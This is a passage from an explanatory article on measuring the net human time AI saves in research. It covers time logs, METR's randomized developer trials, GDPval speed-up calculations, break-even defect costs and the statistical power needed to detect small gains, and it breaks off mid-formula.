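Of the 60 minutes, 27 go to A's result, 17 to C's, 7 each to B's and D's, and 2 to E's. Without the diary entry, the log would account for only 50 minutes, and C's result would appear to have taken less human time than it did. Giving each agent 12 minutes would be simpler, but it would assign E's result six times the minutes it took and A's less than half.

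The rule is still approximate. Within a window, a message that took eight minutes to write counts the same as one that took 20 seconds. The errors should partly cancel over a long project, except for agents whose output needs a lot of reading but few replies, for which the diary is more reliable.

### A log to start before the work

If nobody records the hours, they have to come from memory. Iacono (2026) is unusually open about this in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, an audit of 40 studies of AI models. He produced the paper with GPT-5.6 Sol Pro over two days in July 2026 and documents the process as a case of AI-assisted research. The model proposed studies to include, compared dates, ran calculations, drafted passages and criticised the argument. Iacono opened the sources, made every coding decision, checked the numerical summaries and rewrote the manuscript.

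Iacono also states that he kept no time log during the work and reconstructed the division of labour afterwards. Two days could mean 10 hours of work or 28. Without a log, nobody can tell how much of that time went into opening sources, which is verification, and how much into rewriting, which may have been rework. He froze the data on 17 July, but the paper includes a note on models released up to 27 July, and readers can't tell whether the two days cover that note. He therefore makes no claim about how much time the AI saved, although he could have published a large speed-up by dividing a guess at the unaided time by two days.

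Old chat logs would narrow the range of estimates for steering time, because messages are timestamped. They would help much less with verification, since much of it happens outside the chat. People also remember small, repeated checks least reliably, and checks that find no problems are easy to forget.

A short sheet avoids most of this if somebody opens it before the first prompt, while still choosing the problem. Lijo's model of checking separates the minutes spent specifying a task, waiting, checking and repairing, and the sheet can follow it with three labels, since specifying and any chargeable waiting both count as steering. The researcher adds a line whenever her activity changes, rounds to five minutes, and starts a new attempt number when she gives up on an approach. The "Who" column also records whether the person knows the subject. With her lines added up by day, the researcher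 who needed 18 hours for her agent-assisted analysis might have had this sheet:

| Day | Attempt | Who | Activity | Minutes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | Researcher, own field | Steering | 150 | Draft delivered |
| Monday | 1 | Researcher, own field | Verification | 90 | Failed, abandoned |
| Tuesday | 2 | Researcher, own field | Steering | 180 | Draft delivered |
| Wednesday | 2 | Researcher, own field | Verification | 360 | Found dropped records |
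| Thursday | 2 | Researcher, own field | Rework | 300 | Accepted after recomputing main numbers |

If a colleague or referee checks the analysis before she accepts it, their minutes go on a new line under their name. An error found after Thursday goes below the total, with the date and how long it took to fix.

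## Estimating what the work would have taken without AI

The time sheet adds up to 18 hours, but the 40 hours for doing the analysis by hand is the researcher's own guess. If the work would really have taken her 25 hours, she saved 7 hours rather than 22, and a more careful log of her time with the agent would not reveal the mistake.

Nobody can observe the time AI saves on a single task, because a person does the task either with AI or without it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Repeating the task by hand afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because the person already knows which records cause trouble and roughly what the answer should be. Lijo points out that a study in which people do each task once, with or without AI, can measure the average saving over many tasks but not the saving on any one of them.

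A group therefore needs a substitute for the missing hours. The four main ones are listed here from the most to the least trustworthy.

| Substitute | Where the unaided hours come from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Tasks that chance assigned to people working without AI | People may refuse to work without AI |
| Matched tasks | The same task or a similar one, done by hand | The people or the tasks may differ |
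| Forecast before the work | An estimate written down before anyone knows how the work will go | Depends on the forecaster's judgement |
| Expert estimate after the work | An estimate by someone who has seen the result | Hindsight, and sometimes an interest in a large number |

Random assignment is the best method because chance decides which tasks get AI, so differences in difficulty tend to even out as the number of tasks grows. Matching removes only the differences that somebody thought of. Both methods use actual hours worked without AI, whereas forecasts and estimates made afterwards do not. A forecast is better than a later estimate because nobody can adjust it to fit how the work turned out. Schwartz, who had done the work himself, estimated afterwards that his physics paper would have taken three to five months without AI.

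The ranking has exceptions. For example, if a researcher has done fifty similar analyses, their forecast of how long the next one will take may be more accurate than an estimate from a badly matched comparison.

### METR's trial in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran with the AI tools of February to June 2025. Those tools are now long out of date, but the trial is still one of the most careful attempts to measure how long work takes without AI.

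METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they already knew well. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real issues, such as bugs or new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that issue. Developers who were allowed AI could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

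Studies that count finished tasks or lines of code can show a gain when AI merely writes longer code or people split their work into smaller pieces. Listing the issues before the coin flip prevented this common distortion, because the tasks were fixed in advance and only the time could change.

After finishing an issue, the developer submitted the code for review, usually by another developer, and made any changes the reviewer asked for. Developers reported the time they spent before and after the review, so their totals include steering, verification, rework and abandoned attempts with AI. The trial therefore measures net gain, except that it leaves out the reviewers' hours.

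The developers completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Allowing AI made issues take 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off on average, with 34 economists predicting a cut of 39% and 54 machine-learning experts a cut of 38%.

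A belief like that makes the estimated baseline too high. Suppose an issue took 119 minutes with AI and, by the trial's average, would have taken 100 minutes without it. A developer who believes that AI cut the time by 20% would estimate the unaided time at about 149 minutes and claim to have saved half an hour, when AI had added 19 minutes.

To find out where the time went, the team labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand, in steps of about ten seconds, and analysed the 84 hours that passed its quality checks. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, about 4% waiting for it, and some writing prompts. Their screens were also idle somewhat more often.

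Checking took 9% of the time, or about 11 minutes on a 119-minute issue, so it explains only part of the slowdown. But three quarters of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote, and more than half said they often had to make major changes. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then threw the changes away and did it by hand.

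Becker and colleagues looked for faults in the experiment that could have produced the slowdown. Self-reported times don't seem to be the cause. On the issues with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% by the developers' own reports. Developers rarely broke the rules, using AI three times across 54 recorded issues where it was forbidden. Lower-quality work might also have cost time later. After review, developers spent an average of 15 minutes changing work done with AI and 9 minutes changing work done without it, but this difference could be due to chance.

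The setting probably explains more. AI slowed the developers most on the kinds of issues they knew best, and it didn't slow them on the issues where they had forecast the largest time savings. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the 19% to other developers, other kinds of work or later models. In research, the closest parallel is a scientist working on a familiar problem in her own specialty. A scientist entering a new field might have saved time even with the tools of 2025.

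Developers were wrong about how AI would change the time an issue took, but they could tell long issues from short ones. For issues done without AI, the correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59. A group that has to rely on forecasts should therefore ask how long the work would take by hand, and never how much time AI will save. It can also do a few of the tasks by hand to check the forecasts. If those take 20% longer than forecast, it should raise its other baselines by about 20%.

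### When people won't work without AI

In the follow-up that began in August 2025, METR used the same design with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time AI appeared to save time, though neither group's result rules out that it made no difference. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

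METR considers these figures weak evidence, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept working this way.

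Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three, for a total of 4.3 hours out of 20, or 21.5%. If she keeps those three tasks out of the study, the researchers will measure a saving of 5%, however carefully they randomize the remaining seven.

A similar bias can arise after tasks are randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned that way. If people abandon the longest unaided tasks, the average time for the remaining unaided tasks is too short, and AI looks less useful than it is.

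METR concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. The size of the gap is unknown because developers held back tasks based on their beliefs about AI, and in the first trial such beliefs were wrong by about 40 percentage points. Developers in that trial did, however, correctly predict which issues AI would help with most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) found a similar pattern in the new data, estimating a 12% speed-up on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour and 5% on the others.

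METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, which might persuade more people to follow the rules. It is also considering having researchers set the tasks, as many laboratory studies do, though this would make the tasks less realistic. A third option is to randomize people instead of tasks, so that each person works either always or never with AI. This would prevent people from holding back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join.

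A research group can make people less likely to keep tasks out of the random draw by assigning only one task in ten, rather than half, to be done without AI, although its baseline will be less precise. It should also list every task that people do keep out, with a forecast of the hours each would take without AI. If the excluded tasks make up 5% of the forecast hours, the bias is probably small. If they make up half, the group has measured AI's effect only on the tasks people were most willing to do without it.

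The baseline may also change. Becker and colleagues note that developers who rely on AI may become slower without it, so a later comparison would show a speed-up even if the tool had not improved. A group should therefore keep its old unaided times and state when it measured them.

### Why one trial gives 19%, 24% and 34%

METR published the data from its first trial, and Lijo used them to reproduce the 19% result exactly. He also showed that the same 246 issues give larger figures when an analyst summarizes them differently.

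Two imaginary tasks show why the summary matters. Suppose, impossibly, that the same person could do each of them for the first time twice.

| Task | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Long | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Both together | 11 | 7 | 0.64 |

The geometric mean ratio is the square root of 2 × 0.5, which is 1, so it shows no change. The ratio of means divides the average time with AI, 3.5 hours, by the average time without it, 5.5 hours, which gives 0.64, a saving of 36%. A plain average of the two ratios gives 1.25, which would be a slowdown of 25%.

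The geometric mean gives a short task as much weight as a long one, so it describes what AI does to a typical task. The ratio of means gives every hour the same weight. Lijo recommends the ratio of means because managers want to know how many hours the tool saved. It is also the right choice for an account of human hours, because the human-time ratio for a set of projects compares total hours.

METR's 19% is a geometric mean ratio. It comes from the equation

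log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

where T is the time an issue took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the remaining variation. Because the equation uses logarithms, β measures a proportional change. It came out at about 0.17, and e raised to that power is 1.19, or 19% more time.

The forecast F corrects for chance differences in difficulty that random assignment left between the two groups of issues. Developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes of unaided work for the issues on which they could use AI and 106 minutes for the others, so the issues with AI were probably somewhat harder. Each of the two summaries can be calculated with or without this correction, which gives four figures for the slowdown.

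| Summary | Adjusted for the forecasts | Not adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean ratio | 19% | 23% |
| Ratio of means | 24% | 34% |

The adjusted figures are better because the difference in difficulty had nothing to do with AI. Which of the two to report depends on whether the question is about the time a typical issue takes, which AI increased by 19%, or about total hours, which it increased by 24%. In the two-task example, the summaries disagree because AI helps with the long task and not the short one. Lijo found little sign of such a pattern in METR's data. The times with AI were more spread out there, and a few very long issues raise an average of hours more than they raise a geometric mean.

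The estimated 19% slowdown is also uncertain. Lijo recalculated its interval by leaving out each developer in turn, a method suited to small groups. The new interval runs from a saving of 0.2% to a slowdown of 41.6%, so it just includes zero, whereas METR's own interval does not. The follow-up result also depends on how the data are summarized, since the 18% saving among returning developers becomes 25% when calculated as a ratio of means.

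These averages don't show how often AI helped. Suppose three tasks done by hand take 1, 2 and 3 hours, and three similar ones done with AI take 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. On average, AI adds half an hour. It may have added half an hour to every task, or it may have stretched the one-hour task to 3.5 hours and cut half an hour from each of the others, helping with two tasks out of three. The times alone can't distinguish these cases. By this reasoning, Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of METR's issues.

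### Research tasks with a measured baseline

Systematic reviews provide some of the best baselines in research because one of their standard steps is easy to do both with and without AI. In this step, reviewers read each study and copy its details and results into a form, which is slow and produces many errors.

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) tested AI on this step in six reviews already under way. In one group, Claude extracted the data and a person verified them. In a parallel group, people did the whole job. Adjudicators judged the entries without knowing which method had produced them. The comparison covered 9,341 items of data from 63 studies.

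The AI-assisted method reduced extraction time by a median of 41 minutes per study. Its accuracy was 91.0%, compared with 89.0% for people alone, and major errors were about equally common, at 2.5% and 2.7%. The time saving therefore did not come from letting more errors through. The 9% of items that were still wrong after a person verified them are escaped defects.

The time saved is less certain than the accuracy because the researchers found it hard to track time consistently. Multiplying the median by 63 would not reliably give the total hours saved, since a few very long or very short extractions could change the total without changing the median.

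*Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* shows how much human review can reduce the time AI saves. People needed an average of 36 minutes per extraction, while the customized model needed 26.6 seconds, making it about 80 times faster. A person then spent 13 minutes reviewing the output, so the human work fell by a factor of about 2.8.

Tasks can also be randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* describes a pilot in which two medical researchers each did 360 extraction tasks, half of them with suggestions from a model called LEADS. The suggestions cut the average time per task from 113.9 to 83.3 seconds and raised accuracy from 0.80 to 0.85. With only two participants, the pilot can't show how other researchers would do.

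Even with measured hours, a group has to decide which unaided process to compare with. In *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials* (2021), reviewers extracted data from 75 trials by hand in 21.6 hours, and second reviewers checked the results in another 10.7 hours. For the same trials, people needed 17.9 hours to review and correct the output of an older tool called ExaCT. If a second reviewer still checks everything, the tool saves 3.7 of the 21.6 hours, or 17%. If the person who corrects the output replaces the second reviewer, the tool saves 14.4 of the full 32.3 hours, or 45%. The larger figure is fair only if one person correcting the tool's output finds as many errors as a second reviewer checking a colleague's work.

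Data extraction is an unusually favourable case. The answer is in the paper, so a reviewer can find it and compare it with what was extracted, and two people can do the same task independently. Few groups will pay a second team to repeat a whole research project by hand.

### Asking experts what the AI replaced

For larger projects, someone usually has to estimate the baseline. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (Kim, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes CoDaS, a system that searches data from fitness trackers and phones for signs of illness. Its agents propose possible signals, test them, debate the evidence for and against each one, and draft a report. Twelve clinicians spent about 25 active hours in total reviewing its findings. They tended to consider a finding valid when the system had given it high confidence, but they gave lower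 ratings to its added clinical value and to their own confidence in acting on it.

The 25 hours are a measured part of the verification time, but the labour the system replaced is much harder to establish. One of the three data sets had 5,508 features, and Kim and colleagues say exploring candidates on this scale by hand would be challenging. An expert asked how many days of human work the system saved must first imagine what people would have done without it. They might have tested every feature, or picked thirty plausible ones and stopped.

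Suppose people spend five working days on a project with AI, and three experts estimate that the unaided work would have taken 10, 25 and 60 days. The human-time ratio is then 0.5, 0.2 or 0.08. The experts may all be competent but have different projects in mind. A group can narrow the range by writing down exactly what the unaided version would include, such as which features to test and how to check the results. It should ask the experts separately, without telling them how long the work took with AI, and publish every answer, because an average would hide the disagreement.

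Agreement among experts would not prove that their estimates were right. In METR's first trial, the average forecasts of economists and machine-learning experts were one percentage point apart. Both groups predicted that AI would save a lot of time, but the trial found a slowdown. Experts who share an assumption about AI will agree even if it is false. Their estimates are more credible if they have also estimated projects that people did without AI, so that readers can see how far off they usually are.

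### Work that nobody would have done by hand

Some of the work AI adds to a project has no unaided baseline, because nobody would have done it without AI. The mathematician Terence Tao says AI has made his work "richer and broader", with more graphics, more code and deeper literature searches, but he still does the core mathematics with pen and paper. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, he thinks a paper without these additions would not take much less time today than it used to.

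Suppose a paper takes 100 hours with AI and includes plots and a literature search that would have taken 60 hours by hand. Without AI, the author would have left them out and finished a plainer paper, also in 100 hours. A baseline that includes the additions is 160 hours, which makes AI seem to have saved 60. The correct baseline for time saved is the plainer paper, so AI saved no time, though this comparison does not measure the improvement in the paper.

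The improvement has some value to this author, but less than 60 hours' worth, because she would not have spent that long on it. She can say how many hours she would have been willing to spend. If she says ten, she can report ten hours' worth of extra quality next to the time saved, without adding the two together.

METR's trials had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In the first, developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, although the difference could have been due to chance. One said some tedious changes were worth making only because AI was available. In the follow-up, some developers said they had started choosing kinds of task that suited the agents. Fixing the list of tasks in advance keeps such work from inflating the number of finished tasks, but it can't stop people from doing more within each task.

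To separate the two kinds of work, a group can ask before a project starts whether it would do the project without AI, and in what form. This sets the baseline before anyone has seen how much the agents can produce. If the group would not have done the project without AI, it can still report its human hours per result, but it has no unaided hours to compare them with, so it should not claim to have saved time.

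## Calculating the net gain

One sum gives the net gain:

net gain = unaided baseline − (set-up + steering + verification + rework + failed attempts)

Only the project's own share of set-up time counts. All hours spent on an abandoned attempt, including steering and checking, go into the last term to avoid double counting.

A hypothetical project would take 40 hours by hand. With AI, the team spends 3 hours on set-up, 8 on steering, 14 on verification, 7 on rework and 5 on failed attempts. The table adds these hours to the project's total one category at a time.

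| Costs charged | Hours with AI | Hours saved | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 8 | 32 | 5.0 |
| Plus set-up | 11 | 29 | 3.6 |
| Plus verification | 25 | 15 | 1.6 |
| Plus rework | 32 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Plus failed attempts | 37 | 3 | 1.08 |

If the team counted only steering, it would report a fivefold speed-up. The net gain is 3 hours, or 7.5% of the baseline.

A gain this small is the difference between two much larger numbers, so a modest error in either can eliminate it. If verification takes 16.8 hours instead of 14, an overrun of 20%, the net gain falls to 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes. If the work would have taken 36 hours by hand, using AI added an hour, and the baseline would be off by only 10%, which is a small error for an estimate.

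### The ceiling on the speed-up

If the AI never made a mistake, the team would avoid the 12 hours of rework and failed attempts. The team would still spend 3 hours on set-up, 8 on steering and 14 on checking, because only checking would show that the output was right. Those 25 hours limit the speed-up to 40/25, or 1.6.

Computer scientists know this kind of limit as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer can't speed up the part of a program that has to run one step at a time. To derive it for this project, let B be the unaided baseline. Suppose people still have to spend a fraction f of B, and AI does the rest s times as fast as a person would. The total time is then fB + (1 − f)B/s. Dividing B by this total gives

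speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

As AI gets faster, the term with s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/f, the baseline divided by the hours AI doesn't remove. In the invented project, f is 25/40, or 0.625. An AI ten times as fast as a person gives a speed-up of 1.51, and one a hundred times as fast gives 1.59. If nobody has to wait while the AI runs, its speed doesn't affect the human hours.

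Lijo defines the ceiling as the unaided time divided by the time a person spends specifying the task, waiting and checking. The ceiling applies regardless of the AI's error rate, and accuracy benchmarks don't measure any of the three times it depends on. To raise it, the team has to spend fewer hours. Halving its steering time would raise the ceiling to 40/21, or 1.9, while halving its verification time instead would raise it to 40/18, or 2.2. A more accurate AI can make it reasonable to check less, but this raises the ceiling only if people do check less.

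### GDPval's review-and-redo calculation

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) claims a roughly hundredfold speed-up and a similar saving in cost on GDPval, a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations that experienced professionals wrote from their own work. It cautions that both figures cover only the model's running time and price. The net gain can be much smaller once human supervision and review are counted.

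The accompanying paper, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), adds some of the human work back into the calculation. It considers an expert who gives a task to a model, reviews the output, and does the task by hand if the output isn't good enough. The models it tested are out of date, but the method works for any model.

Across the 220 tasks analysed, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task by hand. The experts reported these times, and other professionals checked them. Graders took 109 minutes to review an output, measured by tracking software. GPT-5 ran for about 4.5 minutes, and graders rated its output better than the expert's in 39% of comparisons.

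With one try, the expert always spends the 4.5 minutes and the 109, then has a 61% chance of spending another 404:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

Dividing 404 by 360 gives a speed-up of 1.12. If the expert instead keeps asking for new outputs until one is good enough, each try takes 113.5 minutes and succeeds 39% of the time. The expert then needs about 2.6 tries (1/0.39) on average, which take 291 minutes and give a speed-up of 1.39.

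| Model | Win rate | Model time only | One try | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The last three columns are speed-ups compared with an expert working by hand. GPT-4o ran the fastest but helped the expert least, and the expert would have finished sooner without it. The better models took longer to run, so the speed-up in model time fell from 327 to 90, while the speed-up for the whole workflow rose. Ranking the models by running time would therefore reverse their ranking by whole-workflow speed-up.

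The formula also gives the win rate above which trying a model saves time. One try takes 113.5 minutes and avoids 404 minutes of work if it succeeds, so it saves time on average only if the win rate exceeds 113.5/404, or about 28%. The same threshold applies to repeated tries. Below it, every further try loses more time, which is why GPT-4o does even worse when the expert keeps trying.

### What a failed output costs

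The figure of 1.12 assumes that an expert throws away every output that loses to human work and starts again, which is often too pessimistic. When other experts re-rated GPT-5's losing outputs, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the expert preferred the model's version. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". If an expert redid only the bad and catastrophic outputs, the average task would take about 185 minutes, a speed-up of 2.2, but some of the work delivered would be worse than the expert's own.

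Lijo replaces the assumption with a range. The speed-up is 1.12 if a failed output takes a full redo to fix. If it takes no time to fix, the expert spends only 4.5 minutes waiting and 109 reviewing, so the speed-up rises to 404/113.5, or 3.56. This upper bound is another case of Amdahl's law and doesn't depend on the quality of the model. Even a model that answered instantly and was always right would give a speed-up of no more than 404/109, or 3.7, as long as an expert spent 109 minutes reviewing each output.

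The 109 minutes only approximate the time a user would spend reviewing the model's work. Graders were ranking two or more pieces of work, which may take longer than reading one. But they didn't have to put their names to the result, and someone who did might check more carefully. Patwardhan and colleagues point out other ways their calculation understates the gain from using the model. An expert who tries again can improve the prompt, and gets quicker at reviewing. The calculation also leaves out the time spent reviewing work done by hand, although many workplaces would review that too.

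Other omissions make AI look better than it should, so 1.12 isn't a true minimum. The calculation includes no steering time, because each task came with a complete prompt and all its files. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. With one try, the expert saves 44 minutes per task, but would save nothing if it took 44 minutes to write down context they wouldn't have needed for themselves.

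The calculation also multiplies an average failure rate by an average task length, but models failed more often on long tasks. Suppose one task takes 100 minutes by hand and has a 60% win rate, and another takes 700 minutes and has a 20% win rate. The averages are 400 minutes and 40%, so the formula predicts 0.6 × 400, or 240, minutes of redoing per task. The actual figure is the average of 0.4 × 100 and 0.8 × 700, or 300 minutes. With 109 minutes of review per task, the predicted speed-up is 1.15, but the actual result is a slight slowdown. Research projects are usually long, so anyone applying the formula to them should calculate each project separately and add up the hours.

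### Newer GDPval results

Models have become much better at these tasks since GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.2 beat or tied with experts in 70.9% of comparisons and worked more than 11 times as fast. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Because these rates include ties, they aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's 39%, which counts only wins.

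OpenAI hasn't published a matching update of the time calculation, and the table of speed-ups in a later revision of Patwardhan and colleagues' paper still ends at GPT-5. For a rough update, suppose that experts accept every win or tie, still need 109 minutes to review an output, and do something else while the model runs. GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate then gives 404/(109 + 0.151 × 404), or a speed-up of about 2.4 with one try. That is much higher than 1.12 but far below the announced 100. Even if experts accepted every output, the review time would still limit the speed-up to 3.7.

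More recent scores can't be converted into hours saved, because they show which model does better work but not how often an expert would accept that work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports results on GDPval-AA, a version of the benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings, which rank models by comparing them with one another. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points.

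### Putting a price on errors

GDPval's calculation assumes that the expert's review catches every bad output. To allow for the errors that escape, Lijo measures time and errors separately, on the finished work:

- *Time saved* is 1 minus the average time with AI divided by the average time without it.
- *Excess escaped defects* is the share of finished results that contain an error with AI, minus the share that contain one without it.

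If AI saves time without adding errors, or removes errors without taking longer, it is better on both counts and nobody has to weigh one against the other. If it takes longer and adds errors, it is worse on both. The remaining cases are trade-offs, and the decision depends on how much an error costs. Lijo calculates the cost at which the decision changes:

break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task / excess escaped defects per task

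Suppose AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks. The break-even time for dealing with an escaped defect is 18/0.03, or 600 minutes, so AI saves time overall only if the average is below ten hours. For the invented 40-hour project, the net gain is only 3 hours. If using AI led to an escaped defect in one more project in ten, the break-even time would be 30 hours. An error in a published analysis could easily take more time than that to deal with once other people had built on it.

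The same break-even test applies when AI is slower but prevents errors. It is worth using if an error costs more than the extra time needed to prevent it. In one trial that Lijo cites, physicians with access to GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case and scored higher on reasoning. Nobody can calculate the break-even figure for them, because the trial reported a quality score and not an error rate.

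Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported both time and errors in an experiment with management consultants. They gave some of the consultants GPT-4, which came out in 2023. They chose one task because it looked like ordinary consulting work but the model handled it badly.

| Group | Average time | Correct answers | Break-even defect cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% | |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% | 49 minutes |
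| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% | 47 minutes |

Consultants with GPT-4 and the overview saved 11.5 minutes each, but their error rate was 24.5 percentage points higher. Dividing 11.5 by 0.245 gives 47 minutes, and the same calculation for GPT-4 alone gives 49. In both cases, the net gain is therefore zero if each additional wrong answer takes about 48 minutes to deal with.

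That is only slightly longer than the 37.7 minutes the whole task takes by hand. If a colleague spotted each wrong answer at once and redid the task, the extra errors would add an average of 0.245 × 37.7, or 9.2 minutes per task, leaving a saving of 2.3 minutes. But wrong answers aren't marked as wrong, and spending even three extra minutes checking each answer would use up the saving. An error that reached a client would probably take far more than 48 minutes to deal with.

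The model is old and the task was chosen so that it would fail, so the result is weak evidence of how often current AI has this effect. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it were 25% faster and did better work. The consultants saved time on both kinds of task, and only a check of the answers revealed the difference in quality.

### How far to trust the framework

The break-even defect cost, as applied here, comes from one paper by Lijo, an independent researcher. The paper has not been peer reviewed. Lijo wrote it with substantial help from Claude, including on the literature search, code and prose, and says he reviewed all of it. It replaces his April 2026 proposal, which he withdrew partly because one of its measures counted redone work twice.

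Most of the components are standard. The ceiling is Amdahl's law. The break-even cost divides minutes by defects, and health economists have long compared treatments with the same kind of ratio, dividing money by health outcomes. Comparing average times and error rates between randomly assigned groups is ordinary statistics. The only part Lijo claims as new is using the ratio to judge claims about time saved. He also calculated the range of 1.12 to 3.56 for GDPval. Readers can check these results with a calculator.

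The ratio depends on a good audit. If auditors miss half the errors in both groups, the excess looks half as large as it is and the break-even cost looks twice as high, so AI seems safer to use than it is. A single average cost can also mislead when a few errors are much worse than the rest. About 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's losing outputs were "catastrophic", and one such output could cost more than all the others together.

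### Why small gains are hard to detect

People doing similar tasks take very different amounts of time, and this variation can easily hide a small saving. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting the effect it was designed to find, if that effect is real. By convention, power should be at least 80%.

Lijo calculates the statistical power of METR's first trial of developers, which had 246 tasks. The trial's standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary by chance if METR repeated the trial, was 0.080 on the logarithm of the time. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, an effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Here that is 2.8 × 0.080 = 0.224, or a difference of about 25% in time.

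Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many tasks. A 10% effect has a logarithm of 0.095, which is 2.35 times smaller than 0.224, so detecting it takes about 5.5 (2.35²) times as many tasks, or about 1,350. The number of developers would have to grow in proportion, from 16 to nearly 90. The table applies the same calculation to other speed-ups.

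| True speed-up | Tasks needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 26 | |
| 1.25 | About 250 | METR's first trial |
| 1.12 | About 960 | GPT-5 on GDPval, one try |
| 1.10 | About 1,350 | |
| 1.08 | About 2,000 | The invented project |

Testing whether AI saves 3 hours on 40-hour projects would take about 2,000 projects, or roughly 77,000 hours of work. If verification runs over and the saving shrinks to 12 minutes, the test would take close to half a million projects. These estimates assume that other tasks vary as much as METR's did, but research projects may well vary more.

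A small study can also overstate an effect. With METR's standard error, a result is statistically significant only if the measured difference is at least about 17%. If the true speed-up were 1.08, any significant speed-up would overstate the gain at least twofold. When researchers and companies publish mainly their significant results, readers mostly see the exaggerated ones.

The number of people matters as well as the number of tasks, because AI helps some people more than others. In Lijo's simulations of a study with 16 workers, an analysis that treated every task as independent produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 88% of the time. Giving the same 16 people more tasks would not show how the tool affects anyone else.

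Errors are just as hard to measure. Suppose 5% of results contain an escaped defect without AI and 8% with it, the same three extra defects per hundred as in the earlier example. A study would need to audit about 1,050 results from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the standard formula for comparing two percentages. A trial with a few dozen results per group could easily find no significant increase in errors even if AI had caused one.

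A research group with twenty or thirty projects therefore can't establish a net gain of a few per cent. It can still record its hours with AI accurately and give a range for the baseline. If the team on the invented project thinks the work would have taken between 32 and 48 hours by hand, it should report a range from a loss of 5 hours to a gain of 11.

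## Deciding how much to verify

The team on the invented 40-hour project spent 14 of its 37 hours on verification, more than on anything else. If it had halved that time and still found the same errors, its net gain would have been 10 hours instead of 3. But a shorter check usually misses more errors, which somebody has to spend time dealing with later. The right amount of checking depends on how often the AI is wrong, how hard its errors are to find, and how much harm a missed error does.

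### Checking as a search

Lijo treats checking as a search, using a formula that Bernard Koopman set out in a US Navy report in 1946. If a draft contains an error, the checker needs κ (kappa) minutes on average to find it. The model assumes that the chance of finding it in the next minute stays the same however long the search has lasted. The probability of finding it within V minutes is then

s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

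If κ is 5 minutes, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors, ten minutes finds 86% and twenty finds 98%. Each additional five minutes finds 63% of the remaining errors, so it finds fewer than the previous five.

Let q be the probability that a draft contains an error, R the minutes needed to repair an error the checker finds, and c the minutes somebody loses to an error the checker misses. The expected cost of a draft, leaving out the time to specify the task and wait for the AI, is

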